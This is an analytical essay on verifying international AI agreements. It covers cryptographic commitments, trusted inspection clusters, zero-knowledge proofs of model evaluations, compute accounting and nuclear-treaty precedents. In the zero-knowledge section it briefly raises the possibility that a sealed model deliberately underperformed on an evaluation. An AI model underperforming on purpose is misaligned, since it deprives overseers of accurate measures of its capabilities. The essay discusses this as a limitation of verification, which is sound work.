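A government that isn't ready to publish an exact figure can still commit to it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from any text. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different string, so the government can't change the figure later without being noticed. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.

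Suppose the country's exact stock is 1,437,000. The country adds a long random number after this figure and publishes only the hash of the two together. A year later, it publishes the figure and the random number. Anyone can then compute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

Without the random number, a rival could use a laptop to hash all of the about one million whole numbers between 1 million and 2 million in about a second and see which one matches. With a 256-bit random number, there are far too many combinations to try.

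A matching hash doesn't show that the figure was true. If the country had 3 million chips and wrote down 1,437,000, the hash would still match. But the country can't revise the figure after learning what the rival's spies have found or what its own negotiators would prefer. It could get around this by publishing hashes of several different figures and later revealing whichever figure is most convenient. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on one hash for each reporting date and on a day for revealing the figure.

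A government can seal a whole list in a similar way. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a vector commitment, which fixes every entry in a sequence and lets the owner open one entry later without revealing the others. Suppose a country seals a list of 100 data centers with the number of chips at each. Inspectors pick 20 entries at random, the country opens those, and the inspectors visit the sites to count the chips. The other 80 locations stay secret. If 10 of the 100 entries are false, the inspectors have a 90% chance of visiting at least one of them.

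This would answer much of the security objection to listing sites, but it can't reveal a small secret site that the country left off the list.

### Trusted readers and narrow inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares having a neutral third party inspect and report only its conclusion with having the rival country inspect directly. The inspected country may find it easier to believe that a neutral body isn't there to steal secrets, but a neutral body takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service of its own. One compromise is for a national verification office to employ citizens of other countries to interview staff. A third party fails if it leaks information, or if one side comes to believe that it works for the other, as Iraq had reason to believe about its inspectors.

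Restricting what information can leave an inspection protects secrets better than a promise of secrecy does. The paper proposes a trusted cluster, in which the checking side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected side controls the room around them and everything that goes out. The inspected side's code and data go in, and only a short answer comes out. A model with a trillion weights can take up 8 trillion bits, so if each inspection could release only 1,000 bits, stealing the model this way would take 8 billion inspections. But 1,000 bits can hold a sentence of about 125 characters, which might be enough to reveal a training trick.

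AI auditors could reduce this danger because operators can wipe an auditor's memory after each inspection. When the paper came out in 2025, it wasn't clear when AI agents would be good enough for the job. They have improved a lot since then, but each side would still have to trust whoever trained the auditor.

Inspectors could also visit a data center to check one agreed fact, such as the number of chips and their serial numbers. They would learn where the building is, so this suits sites whose locations are already public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats locations as fairly safe to disclose. It argues that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This comparison is only partly convincing, because each superpower could already see most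 of the other's bases from space and had submarines at sea that would survive an attack. A country that lost its largest data centers might have no equivalent reserve.

An inspection limited to one agreed fact becomes less useful when a different fact becomes more important. If inspectors count only specialized AI chips, a country that wants to cheat may try to use other kinds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors for later research. It also covers only technical feasibility and sets aside commercial objections and questions of sovereignty, which governments would probably raise first.

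### Proving a fact about a computation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how one works for AI. The developer first commits to the model's weights with a short fingerprint, then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations. Multiplying two tables of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does, becomes many small equations made up of multiplications and additions. Finally, the developer proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values.

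With such a proof, a developer could show a foreign government that a sealed model scored 32% on a sealed set of questions. The government would learn the score but not the weights or the questions, which addresses both the commercial and the security reasons for withholding the result. The government still wouldn't know whether the sealed model was the one the developer uses, or whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

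The proofs also take a lot of extra computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit considers them too inefficient for checking large training runs. Shavit instead proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights and send hashes of them to a server the inspectors trust. Inspectors would then use a neutral cluster to check the logs from a sample of chips.

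In compute accounting, inspectors compare the total work they have confirmed with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data center runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days, and inspectors can account for 95% of that. The unaccounted-for 90,000 chip-days equal 1,000 chips running the whole time. That is too few for a very large training run, but a hundred such data centers would have 100,000 chips unaccounted for.

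An honest developer can also declare less computation than its chips perform. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeat some calculations to save memory. Inspectors who didn't know about the repeated calculations would suspect that a third of the work was hidden.

A record of network traffic would give inspectors another way to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides can trust the record later. The design doesn't address clusters a country never declared.

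### What is ready to use

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible various mechanisms were and how long each would take to prepare:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in declared data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | High | Under 1 year |
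| Testing a model inside a secure part of a chip | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The two years since then help only if people have been doing the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found in 2025 that most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no attention. Britain's AI Security Institute had run an encouraging pilot of confidential model tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but a pilot among partners who trust each other doesn't show that the method would withstand a hostile state. The paper cites an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies that Intel and its competitor AMD build into chips for this kind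 of purpose.

The low-tech mechanisms could start soonest, and two of them rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. For scale, OpenAI credited 287 contributors when it released GPT-4. If 300 people know about a false declaration and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. Real chances aren't independent, because intimidation by the state would affect all the employees. This check will also weaken as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know.

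### How similar disclosures worked for weapons

In May 2010, the United States revealed that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile as of the previous September. Outside researchers had estimated about 5,200 in early 2009. The government went on to release totals for each year up to 2017, but in 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the 2018 figure and didn't explain why. The Biden administration published the missing figures in 2021, then no more until 2024, when the most recent total was 3,748.

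The two warhead totals that the Trump administration had withheld were 3,785 and 3,805, close to the 3,822 it had already published for 2017. Withholding them protected very little, which suggests that a national total for AI chips might be equally safe to release once outsiders have a good estimate. But the episode also shows how easily a government can stop a voluntary disclosure. Britain made a smaller retreat in 2021, when it stopped publishing how many warheads it had available for use and gave only a ceiling of 260 for the whole stockpile, in effect a range with no lower end.

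The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, combined several forms of disclosure. The two countries exchanged detailed data every six months and published only totals. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. By early 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

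Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the regular data exchanges ended that year, about three years before the treaty expired in February 2026. President Putin said Russia couldn't admit Americans to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. But Russia also stopped sending data, which didn't require access to any base, and it linked its return to a change in American policy toward Ukraine, so better covers to hide the warheads from inspectors wouldn't have helped.

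Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to file yearly declarations about high-security laboratories, defense programs and unusual outbreaks of disease. Only about 70 filed in a typical year in the early 2010s, and roughly 100 of nearly 190 members have filed in recent years. Nobody routinely checks the declarations. The Soviet Union filed them from the start while hiding the largest biological weapons program in history, so filing a declaration is poor evidence that a state is being honest.

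The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which started in the early 1990s, asks states to report their imports and exports of major weapons such as tanks and warships. One country's reported exports can be checked against another's reported imports. A record 126 states reported for 2001, but fewer than 60 did in some later years. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States was listing its own arms sales to Taiwan. China resumed in 2007, after the United States had dropped those entries.

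The number of participants would matter less for AI compute, because China and the United States have most of the world's chips. A channel between only those two could cover more than 80% of the world's AI computing power, and even a register with 150 members would be of limited use without China or the United States. New START is therefore the closest structural precedent, and it lasted as long as both sides thought they benefited from it.

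### Why bargaining secrets need an exchange

A state can report a range without revealing the address an attacker would need, or let a neutral reader examine a method without exposing it to competitors. Both give a rival useful information while leaving out what would harm the state. This doesn't work for a state that benefits from its rival's doubt, because any information that reduces the doubt harms the state.

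In the earlier bargaining example, the weak state received a share of 0.6 instead of 0.3 because its rival thought it was probably strong. If a neutral inspector truthfully reported that the state was weak and revealed nothing else, the state would still lose 0.3. Disclosing a range would cause the same loss if the range were narrow enough to rule out strength. From a wider range, the rival would learn little that mattered.

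The weak state would therefore want at least 0.3 in return for the truth. Its rival would gain exactly 0.3 from learning it, so a direct exchange would leave neither side better off. For both to gain, the rival would have to make a concession on some other subject that is worth more to the weak state than the rival loses by making it. The two sides have more to gain when doubt would otherwise cause a contest, because knowing the truth would prevent the contest and they could divide the 0.2 it would have wasted.

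*The IAEA Solution* models a trade of this sort between rivals in a technology race. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, which makes it self-enforcing. China's return to the UN arms register also followed a concession. Letting China report ranges or report late would not have resolved its objection, which was not about the register's form.

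A sealed commitment can help states carry out an exchange of information, although it doesn't determine what they should get in return. Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, in which a state seals its whole declaration at the start of talks and opens it piece by piece as they progress. The other side can offer something for each piece, knowing that the state can't rewrite the remaining pieces to suit the latest offer. Two rivals could also seal their compute figures and open them on the same day, so that neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If one side refused to open its figure, the other could keep its own sealed and lose nothing.
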